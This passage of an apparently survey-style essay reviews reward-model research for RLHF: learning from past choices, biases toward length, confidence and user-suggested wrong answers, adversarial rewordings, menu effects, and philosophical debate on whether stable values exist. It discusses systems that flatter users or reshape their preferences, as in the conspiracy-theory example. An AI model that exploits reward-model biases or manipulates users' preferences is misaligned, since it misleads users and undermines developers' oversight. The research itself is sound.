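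The remedy Wang and colleagues propose, called P-TTT, stores the past choices in the model's weights. For each past comparison, it takes the model's internal representations of the chosen response, k₊, and the rejected one, k₋, and changes a weight matrix W by

η × v × (k₊ − k₋)ᵀ,

where η sets the size of the change and v is a direction derived from the part of the model that computes the score. New responses that resemble the chosen ones then score higher. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change.

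Suppose the model starts with a score gap of 0.5 between two new responses and the user's history adds 1, for a total of 1.5. Swapping the labels in the history changes its contribution to −1, so the gap becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the prediction reverses. If the history had added only 0.3, the swap would reduce the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 and the prediction would stay the same. Wang and colleagues prove this sign change for a simplified model with one adapted layer. In their experiments, 78 percent of predictions reversed under P-TTT, and accuracy on new comparisons was between 61 and 75 percent, higher than for any other method they tested.

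The reversal rate is high partly because the design makes scores depend on the labels even when the model has misunderstood the user's taste. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the model learned something useful. Larger models might do better with examples in the prompt, and the study included no human users.

Past choices can also help if another model summarizes them first. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write user profiles from small sets of labeled comparisons, again for simulated users. Their specially trained reward model was right 53 percent of the time with no profile, 64 percent with a profile based on two comparisons, 76 percent with one based on 32, and 80 percent with the true profile. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, a method that learns to write such summaries did no better than raw examples, so the benefit may depend on having a strong summarizer or a larger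 reward model.

### Wording and other irrelevant features

*reWordBench* (2025) changes the prompts and responses of an existing benchmark in ways that should not alter the right choice. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) counts 28 kinds of change in reWordBench, including paraphrasing, deleting a random word, and inserting text with an instruction to ignore it. The changes substantially reduced the accuracy of many reward models, and in many of the more adversarial cases accuracy fell below chance. Some changes had little effect on accuracy but moved the scores a great deal, which matters for RLHF when the gap between two responses' scores also changes.

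Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent, for biases. To test for length bias, they used solutions to school mathematics problems: correct ones averaging 171 words, incorrect ones averaging 184, and longer versions of the correct ones averaging 477. The older model was much more likely to choose the correct solution when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one.

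Hedging also lowered scores. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. The models gave a higher score to a confident wrong answer than to the same answer with a hedge, although the hedged version is less misleading.

The models also favored wrong answers that the user suggested. Fein and colleagues used only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. After a wrong suggestion, the models favored the user's answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. In the painkiller example, a user who wrote "I think it's fine to combine them" might make a dangerous answer score higher, even though the user's opinion doesn't change whether the drugs interact.

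Fein and colleagues removed some of these biases without retraining. They averaged a model's internal representations of long answers and of short ones, took the difference between the averages as a direction p, and replaced each representation h with

h − (p·h)p,

where p has length 1. This removes the part of h that lies along the length direction. The method reduced biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list, and average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than a percentage point. It didn't work for deference to users, because removing that also made the models worse at recognizing when a user was right.

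Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, define the goal more generally as a score that is statistically independent of attributes that don't affect the true reward. Their method divides the model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from only one. It trains a second scorer to predict preferences from the other part and adjusts the representation to make that scorer fail.

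The same preference labels determine what ends up in each part, which is a problem. If annotators reliably choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so training can favor keeping it in the part that determines the score. Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and flattery in their experiments. But a developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether annotators value the extra detail or are making a mistake.

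### Every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models for irrelevant influences. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the response. A token is a word, a piece of a word or another short string, and each vocabulary had roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

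Appropriately, replacing "greatest" with "best" hardly changed the scores, and negative words scored higher when the question asked for the worst thing ever. When asked for the best thing ever, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When asked for the worst, the models on average did the opposite, though only five showed this clearly.

Christian and colleagues compare this with a framing effect in people, who pay more attention to a vacation's good points when choosing one and to its bad points when deciding which to cancel. The pattern may not be an error in a reward model, because "murder" and "ransomware" are both hopeless answers to the question about the greatest thing and there is little reason to separate them. The same insensitivity to differences among harmful responses would be a problem, because developers need the model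 to tell a mildly harmful answer from a very harmful one. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators which response is better, and never which is worse, may contribute to the pattern.

A word's frequency in ordinary English is harder to justify as an influence on its score. After accounting for how positive or negative each word was, the researchers found that more common words scored significantly higher in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect the reward models inherit this from the language models they are built on, which are trained to predict common text.

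Models also disagreed with one another. One developer's 2-billion-parameter model put "LOVE" first, while the same developer's 3-billion-parameter model put "freedom" first. To compare the models with people, the researchers used 1.8 million choices that 12,515 visitors to a website had made between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. If we ignore ties, two models would therefore put a random pair of items in the same order about 78 percent of the time, and a model and the visitors about 65 percent.

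The disagreement is better explained by gaps in the preference data than by differences in offsets or units, which don't affect a rank correlation. Preference data contain few one-word answers and almost no stray fragments of code, so the models extrapolated differently to responses unlike any that annotators had compared. They could disagree much less about ordinary chatbot answers.

Some differences from the human rankings were disturbing. The site's visitors, who aren't a representative sample, ranked "Black people" around 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the average rank across models was around 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suggest that mentions of some groups occur disproportionately in unsafe responses that annotators reject, so the words acquire low scores. They didn't trace the scores to particular training data. If the explanation is right, the models learned to score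 the words low because of the contexts in which they appeared.

### Selecting responses across prompts

Prompt offsets matter when a developer keeps only the best 30 percent of responses in a dataset. To measure how well reward models make such selections, *Poolwise* averages the human ratings of the responses they pick.

One experiment trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on a dataset called HelpSteer, in which people rated four responses to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. If r is a response's score, h is its rating, and bars denote averages over the prompt's four responses, the average squared error for a prompt is

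average of [(r − r̄) − (h − h̄)]² + (r̄ − h̄)².

The part in square brackets depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The last term pulls the prompt's average score toward its average rating, which fixes the offset. The researchers trained matched models with the correct average ratings, with those averages shuffled among prompts, and without the last term.

Suppose the responses to one prompt are rated 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the responses to another are rated 2, 1, 1 and 0. All three methods train the model to reproduce the same differences within each prompt. With the correct averages, the model also learns to give the two prompts average scores of 3 and 1. Shuffling the averages might swap these targets. Without the last term, the loss doesn't constrain either prompt's average score.

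At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model trained without averages (95 percent interval 0.072 to 0.160), and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the model trained with shuffled averages. But it was slightly less accurate at picking the better of two responses to the same prompt (75.3 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for the model trained without averages). The smaller models showed the same pattern. A developer who judged these models only by their accuracy within prompts would therefore have chosen the worse one for selecting data.

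### How a free offset can carry information

*Poolwise* also tested six released reward models, three of which had learned only from pairwise preferences. For each prompt, the researchers generated twelve extra answers with other language models and subtracted their average score from the scores of the original responses. This procedure, called centering, removes the prompt's offset but preserves every ranking within the prompt. Responses selected using the raw scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Centering lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points, which would not be expected if the offsets were arbitrary.

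The largest losses, 0.33 and 0.26, were for models trained on pairwise preferences. Pairwise training does not determine the offsets, but the model applies what it has learned about good responses across all prompts. Four correct answers to a prompt will tend to get high scores, and four incorrect answers low ones, so the prompt's average score contains information about how good its answers are.

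Centering removes much of this information. Other language models also tend to answer difficult prompts badly, so subtracting their low average score raises the scores of the dataset's mediocre responses to those prompts. After centering, all six models selected fewer responses to the prompts with the best-rated answers and more to the prompts with the worst-rated ones.

Another test suggests that the useful information comes from how well responses fit their prompts. With the original prompts, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 across the six models. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

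The offsets are still not identified, since another model could fit the same comparisons equally well with useless offsets. The released models' offsets also contain a lot of variation that doesn't match people's judgments. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the models' scores. For five of the six models, a score threshold that kept 30 percent of the responses in part of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60 percent in HelpSteer2.

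Better data selection may not lead to a better chatbot. In a preliminary experiment, language models trained on data selected with raw scores performed about as well as those trained on data selected with centered scores.

### Training on user satisfaction

Ratings determine the offsets but are expensive to collect. Peng, Qi and colleagues (*WildReward*, 2026) instead inferred users' satisfaction from their next messages in real chatbot conversations. A language model sorted these reactions into levels. After discarding the neutral ones, the researchers had about 186,000 responses labeled from 1 (the user rejected the response) to 4 (the user was clearly satisfied).

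The reward model was trained by ordinal regression, which uses the order of the labels without assuming equal steps between them. For each response, the model estimates the probability that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 2.7, which is the mean label under these probabilities. Raising every score for a prompt by 1 would change the predicted labels and worsen the fit, so these data constrain the offsets.

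Peng and colleagues tested WildReward on 948 responses that users had received either well or badly. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen well-received response outscores a randomly chosen badly received one, usually for a different prompt. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. But the test favored WildReward, because the responses came from the same collection of conversations as its training data and were labeled by a similar procedure. On HelpSteer, *Poolwise* found no such advantage. The responses WildReward selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six main models.

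Satisfaction also differs from quality. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct 572 labels that were wrong for this reason. On sensitive requests where refusing was right, the model trained with the corrections was 90 percent accurate, and a version trained without them was 29 percent accurate. Other mistakes are harder to detect from the conversation. A user wrongly told that two painkillers are safe together may thank the chatbot and discover the error later, like the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

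### Models that see all the options at once

In October 2026, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested a commercial model called Jev for menu effects in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* Jev reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. The researchers mostly had it classify short requests, such as customers' messages to a bank. They measured the log-odds of the correct label against its strongest rival, then added a third label. Under Luce's axiom, adding that label should not change those log-odds.

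In the two main datasets, adding one label typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52, after the researchers subtracted the random variation between identical requests. A shift of 0.3 would change a probability of 70 percent to about 63 or 76 percent, depending on its direction. Even an unrelated label that received almost no probability shifted the log-odds by at least 0.20. The shift grew with the length of the list, reaching about 1 with 255 options.

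Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label produced a result close to Debreu's bus example. The paraphrase's probability came mostly from the wrong label, so the correct label's probability fell only from 66 to 64 percent. Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 49 percent.

A reward model that scores responses one at a time can't show this effect, because the other responses don't affect each score. Rajput and colleagues confirmed this with another model, Kev-4B, which scores each option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities. Adding a label shifted its log-odds by only 0.01 to 0.03. But adding a paraphrase of the wrong label now reduced the correct label's probability by a large share, nearly as much as Luce's axiom predicts. The odds are stable because of the model's design, so they aren't evidence that annotators' choices obey the axiom.

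Scoring options separately can also reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, the menu effect almost disappeared, but Jev picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. In *Omni-Reward*, language models also judged responses more accurately when comparing two directly than when scoring each one alone. Rajput and colleagues recommend giving Jev the whole list when the goal is to pick an answer, and comparing its probabilities only within the same list.

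## Arguments about whether there are stable values to recover

Annotators' choices can change when the other options on the menu change. Treating this change as an error and looking for the annotators' underlying values assumes that the choices really are inconsistent, and that annotators have values that stay the same while their choices vary. Philosophers and economists have questioned both assumptions.

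### Sen's argument and redescription

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of Sen's examples, a guest chooses a piece of cake before someone else does. Offered a small piece and a medium one, the guest takes the small one, but when there is also a large piece, the guest takes the medium one. No fixed ranking of the three pieces produces both choices, but the guest may think it rude to take the largest piece. In another example, a person accepts an invitation to tea but would stay at home if the host offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the added option provides information about the host.

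Seeing another response can change which answer an annotator prefers, with or without giving a reason for the change. A response that lists every side effect might convince an annotator that the drug interaction is real, who could then sensibly switch from the short painkiller answer to the warning. A garbled copy of the warning might cause the same switch, and so the same votes, without giving any reason for it.

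One reply is to redescribe the options, a strategy examined in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021). If the description of each piece of cake includes what it leaves for the other person, the two menus have no options in common, so the guest's choices can't conflict. Savage replied to Aumann in the same way, and Baccelli objected that this removed state dependence by definition.

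The same objection applies here. As Baccelli and Mongin point out, the consistency condition now holds only because it has nothing to apply to. A guest who chose at random would also satisfy it. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) note that if we include every feature of a decision in the descriptions of its options, each option is available in only one decision, so past choices provide little useful guidance.

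Under full redescription, a reward model would give each response a separate score for every rival it is compared with. Ten responses would become 90 options, such as "the warning when shown with the short answer", and each would appear in only one of the 45 pairs. Votes on one pair would then not help predict votes on another.

Philosophers have tried to limit redescription with rules. John Broome's rule is to distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier objected that a person may not have the preference that would make their choices rational. The guest, for example, might know nothing about manners. We could ask the guest, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that people could answer such questions in more complicated cases, such as those involving anticipated regret.

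We can also restrict how the menu affects value. Suppose the small, medium and large pieces are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the guest, and the embarrassment of taking the largest piece on offer subtracts 1.5. The guest then takes the small piece from the first menu (1 against 0.5) and the medium one from the second (2 against 1 and 1.5). With these values, the guest should also take the large piece if the only alternative is the small one, a prediction that could turn out to be false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favors this general approach of keeping the usual expected-utility formula and constraining the utility function. Baccelli and Mongin consider it impractical for regret, and Schwarz allows that they may be right.

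### Separating values from errors

Any choice can be redescribed so that it counts as correct. If we instead allow that some choices are mistakes, we need to know which ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone is not enough to identify them.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and includes all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits the observed behavior π if p(R) = π. Any reward function fits any behavior π when paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. So even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function.

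A small change to the Bradley–Terry formula shows the problem in preference data. Suppose we multiply every score gap by a number β, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls a rationality parameter. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the better option. If 73 percent of votes favor the warning, β could be 1 and the warning better by 1. But β could also be −1 and the warning worse by 1, in which case annotators tend to pick what is worse by their own values. Both versions predict the same votes on every pair but rank all the responses in opposite orders.

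The second version seems absurd, and we might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the person's behavior, because we only have to apply p to R. A fitting pair therefore can't be much simpler than the behavior itself.
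2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the behavior. One has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is a planner that reverses the sign of any reward before applying p. This adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

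They also argue, without proving it, that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since the correct pair could have the shortest program in a contrived language.

One could object that the same reasoning would make physics impossible, since we can reverse the signs of some quantities in a physical theory without changing its predictions. A physicist who only wants predictions can use either version. But *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, points out that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy them, as well as to predict what people will do. A system that maximized −R would do great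 harm even if −R was part of a model that predicted people's behavior perfectly.

A practical answer to the problem is to assume that annotators choose the better response more often than not, which excludes the negative β. The Bradley–Terry model makes this assumption and also specifies exactly how often people err for each score gap. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation can't establish them. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational, and that a few might be enough to learn the rest from data.

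However, assuming that people are usually right doesn't help identify systematic errors, such as mistaking length for quality. Other evidence can help. If an annotator prefers a block of code but changes their mind after someone points out a security flaw in it, the first choice was probably a mistake. This still assumes that the better-informed choice is closer to what the person values, but few people would dispute that here. Evidence about the brain would need interpreting too. In a discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of someone's brain wouldn't help without a function that takes the model and outputs the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

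### Four candidates for a stable value

Suppose an annotator compares three answers to a question about painkillers, two at a time, under four framings. Answer A includes a warning, B is short, and C lists every side effect. The first framing asks which answer is better. The second reverses the order of the answers, and the third asks the annotator to justify the choice. In the fourth, the annotator first reads a news story about a patient who suffered a rare side effect. The annotator chooses A over B under all four framings. They choose B over C under the first three, but C over B after reading the story.

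To begin with, assume that the annotator makes no random errors and ranks the answers consistently within each framing. Under the first three framings, the ranking must then be A, B, C. After the story, B is last, but we don't know whether A or C is first. Here are four proposals for what the annotator values:

| Proposed value | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of choices, with equal weights | A | B, by 75 to 25 percent | A, by at least 75 to 25 percent |
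| Unanimous choice across framings | A | Neither | A, or neither if C wins after the story |
| Informed or reflective preference | Probably A | Open | Open |
| Value that includes the framing | A under all four | B under three, C after the story | A under three, open after the story |

Averaging across framings always gives an answer, but someone has to choose the weights. If the framing with the story gets more than half of the weight, C beats B. Averaging values instead of choices can also change the result. If B is better by 1 under each of the first three framings and C is better by 5 after the story, C is ahead by 0.5 on average, but the choices alone don't show how large these differences are.

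Under Bernheim and Rangel's unanimity rule, an option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This must hold across menus and across what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of a choice that may affect behavior but that a planner considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. No rule consistent with every choice the planner counts as relevant can rank more options than this one. The rule leaves options unranked where choices conflict.

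The rule needs more than pairwise data. Suppose someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. Using only these choices, the rule makes each option unambiguously worse than another, which creates a cycle. If we also know that the person picks a when all three are available, c is no longer unambiguously better than a, and the cycle disappears. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces cycles when the data cover every finite menu, but a developer who has only pairwise comparisons can't rely on that proof.

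Random errors can also prevent unanimity. If our annotator chose A over B 95 percent of the time under every framing, four votes, one per framing, would all favor A 81 percent of the time. With 50 framings, that would fall to 8 percent, although the preference would be no weaker. A developer could collect several votes per framing and require a large majority in each, but would then have to choose a threshold.

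Bernheim and Rangel allow planners to exclude choices that people made when confused or manipulated. If we exclude the framing with the story, B is unambiguously better than C. But the story could have manipulated the annotator or reminded them of a real risk. As Bernheim and Rangel say of a person who chooses differently in advance and in the moment, we can't tell from the pattern of choices which choice to trust.

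An informed preference is what the annotator would choose after learning the relevant facts, and a reflective one is what they would choose after thinking carefully about their conflicting answers. Either could overturn even the unanimous choice of A, for example if the annotator learned that the warning was medically wrong. The proposal is attractive because all four framings could share the same mistake, but for the same reason, the votes we have can't determine what the annotator would choose with more information or reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann call reflective equilibrium, a well-known philosophical version of this idea, underdefined and disputed. They note that the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values, and that some people in one study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Someone must therefore decide which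 arguments the annotator hears, in what order, and when to stop.

Including the framing in the value removes the conflict between B and C but makes the result harder to use. A chatbot's user won't see the annotator's screen, so perhaps none of the four values applies. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would remain if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. A car is still red when another person picks it, so color belongs in the description. The order of two answers on an annotator's screen doesn't belong there, because it disappears when the system answers the user directly. The news story is harder to classify, because a user who had read it might find the full list reassuring, and the story would then affect the user's experience as well as the annotator's choice.

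The first, second and fourth proposals give the same ranking of A and B without requiring a decision about weights or exclusions. The annotator may therefore have a stable preference for A over B even if there is no single fact about how they rank B and C.

### Preferences that the system changes

The arguments so far assume that the system doesn't affect what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when it does, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who initially objects and values the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further exposure at 100. If we evaluate each step by Bob's preferences at the time, three exposures total 100, and the best policy is to convert him.

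Using his initial preferences would avoid this, but if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the developer learned his preferences, the system would keep him believing in them, and would even pull him back if he changed his mind. Using initial preferences can also lead people into lives they come to dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition will push him into a life that he rates at −10 per step once he is living it.

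Judging everything by a person's final preferences would give the system the most freedom to change them. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

They compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One, which resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, accepts a policy only if every preference the person could come to have ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Another relies on a single privileged set of preferences, such as those the person would have after correcting for biases. Someone has to choose that set, and a system serving it may still change the person's actual preferences.

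Even if we add Bob's state of mind to the description of each outcome, we still have to decide how to compare the outcomes in which he believes in conspiracies with those in which he doesn't. Carroll and colleagues also show that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems desirable, so we can't always determine whose evaluation to use from the mathematical structure alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if we define alignment for chatbots as satisfying expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

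### What annotators' judgments are for

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, and some values can't be measured on a common scale, so a single score may not represent even one person's values. They propose that a system should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

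For the painkiller question, annotators could then say whether each answer meets an agreed standard for health information, instead of which answer they prefer. Someone who finds warnings tedious could still agree that the standard requires one. The standard would give annotators a clearer target, but they would still need to judge how likely the user is to take an interacting medicine, and the wording of the question could still affect their answers. Affected groups may also disagree about what the standard should be.

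Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a developer should follow annotators' judgments in the first place, and distinguishes three answers:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers described their InstructGPT project this way. They favored annotators who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. If an annotator disagrees with the designers, the designers can simply overrule the annotator.
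- **Evidence.** Annotators provide information about facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne places an early Anthropic project here, because its researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them for agreement.
- **Authority.** Annotators help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, as members of a small legislature would.

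Suppose 60 percent of annotators choose the short painkiller answer and 40 percent choose the warning. If annotators are there to apply the designers' views, the split is noise or a sign of unclear instructions, and the designers can settle it. If annotators are evidence about medical facts, the developer should ask pharmacists and may take the majority's answer. If they are evidence about public opinion, the 60–40 split is the finding, and reducing it to "short answer preferred" discards information. If they have authority, the developer needs a fair decision rule, which could be majority rule.

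These roles also differ in how much they require annotators' own values to be stable. Stability matters most when the developer wants to measure what people value. A pharmacist can report that two drugs interact without a settled preference about the answers, and a legislature can make a binding decision even if some members would vote differently next week.

Coyne finds that developers often mix the roles. For example, if a developer removes annotators who disagree with the designers, the remaining annotators can't claim to represent the public. Vague instructions can also mix the roles, because some annotators will guess at company policy while others give their own opinions. Coyne recommends dividing the task so that each part uses the appropriate role. For instance, pharmacists could check the drug interaction while a representative sample of users judged the tone.

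### A defense of ordinary reward models

A developer can accept most of these criticisms and still use a reward model. Bernheim and Rangel adopt an interpretation of economics in which utility functions organize what we know about behavior and predict unobserved choices, but don't have to represent anything in the person's mind. Similarly, a reward model's scores can summarize how annotators tend to vote and accurately predict new votes, even if the annotators had no stable values.

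Bernheim and Rangel also prove that when departures from the standard theory are small, ignoring them gives approximately the right conclusions about welfare. Suppose an annotator values a response at its brevity plus d times its caution, and different framings move d between 0.9 and 1.1. If one response has 2 more units of caution than another and 1 less unit of brevity, it is better under every framing, because the added caution is worth at least 1.8 units of brevity. The framing changes which response is better only when caution and brevity are exchanged at close to one for one, and in those cases the annotator loses little with either response.

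Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values against one another. Choosing the clearer of two summaries is probably such a task. If the model occasionally picks the less clear one because annotators saw the pair in an unusual order, the harm is small.

The defense holds only if the predictions are accurate where the developer uses them and the predicted choices are worth following. Accuracy on a test set supports only the first condition, and only for responses like those in the test. Training a language model on the scores makes the first condition harder to meet, because it moves the model toward high-scoring responses that may be unlike any that annotators have compared. The second condition can fail even when the predictions are perfect. A model that perfectly predicted the ratings Liang and colleagues' shoppers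 gave before learning how their purchases turned out would still have been a poor guide to what the shoppers needed.

Long-term use creates a further difficulty because a system that talks with the same people for months can change how they react to later answers, as in Bob's case. Predicting those reactions more accurately could then make the system better at changing them, without showing whether the change was good for anyone. This difficulty doesn't arise when a developer uses scores to choose the clearer of two drafts, which only requires predicting the reader's reaction to those drafts.
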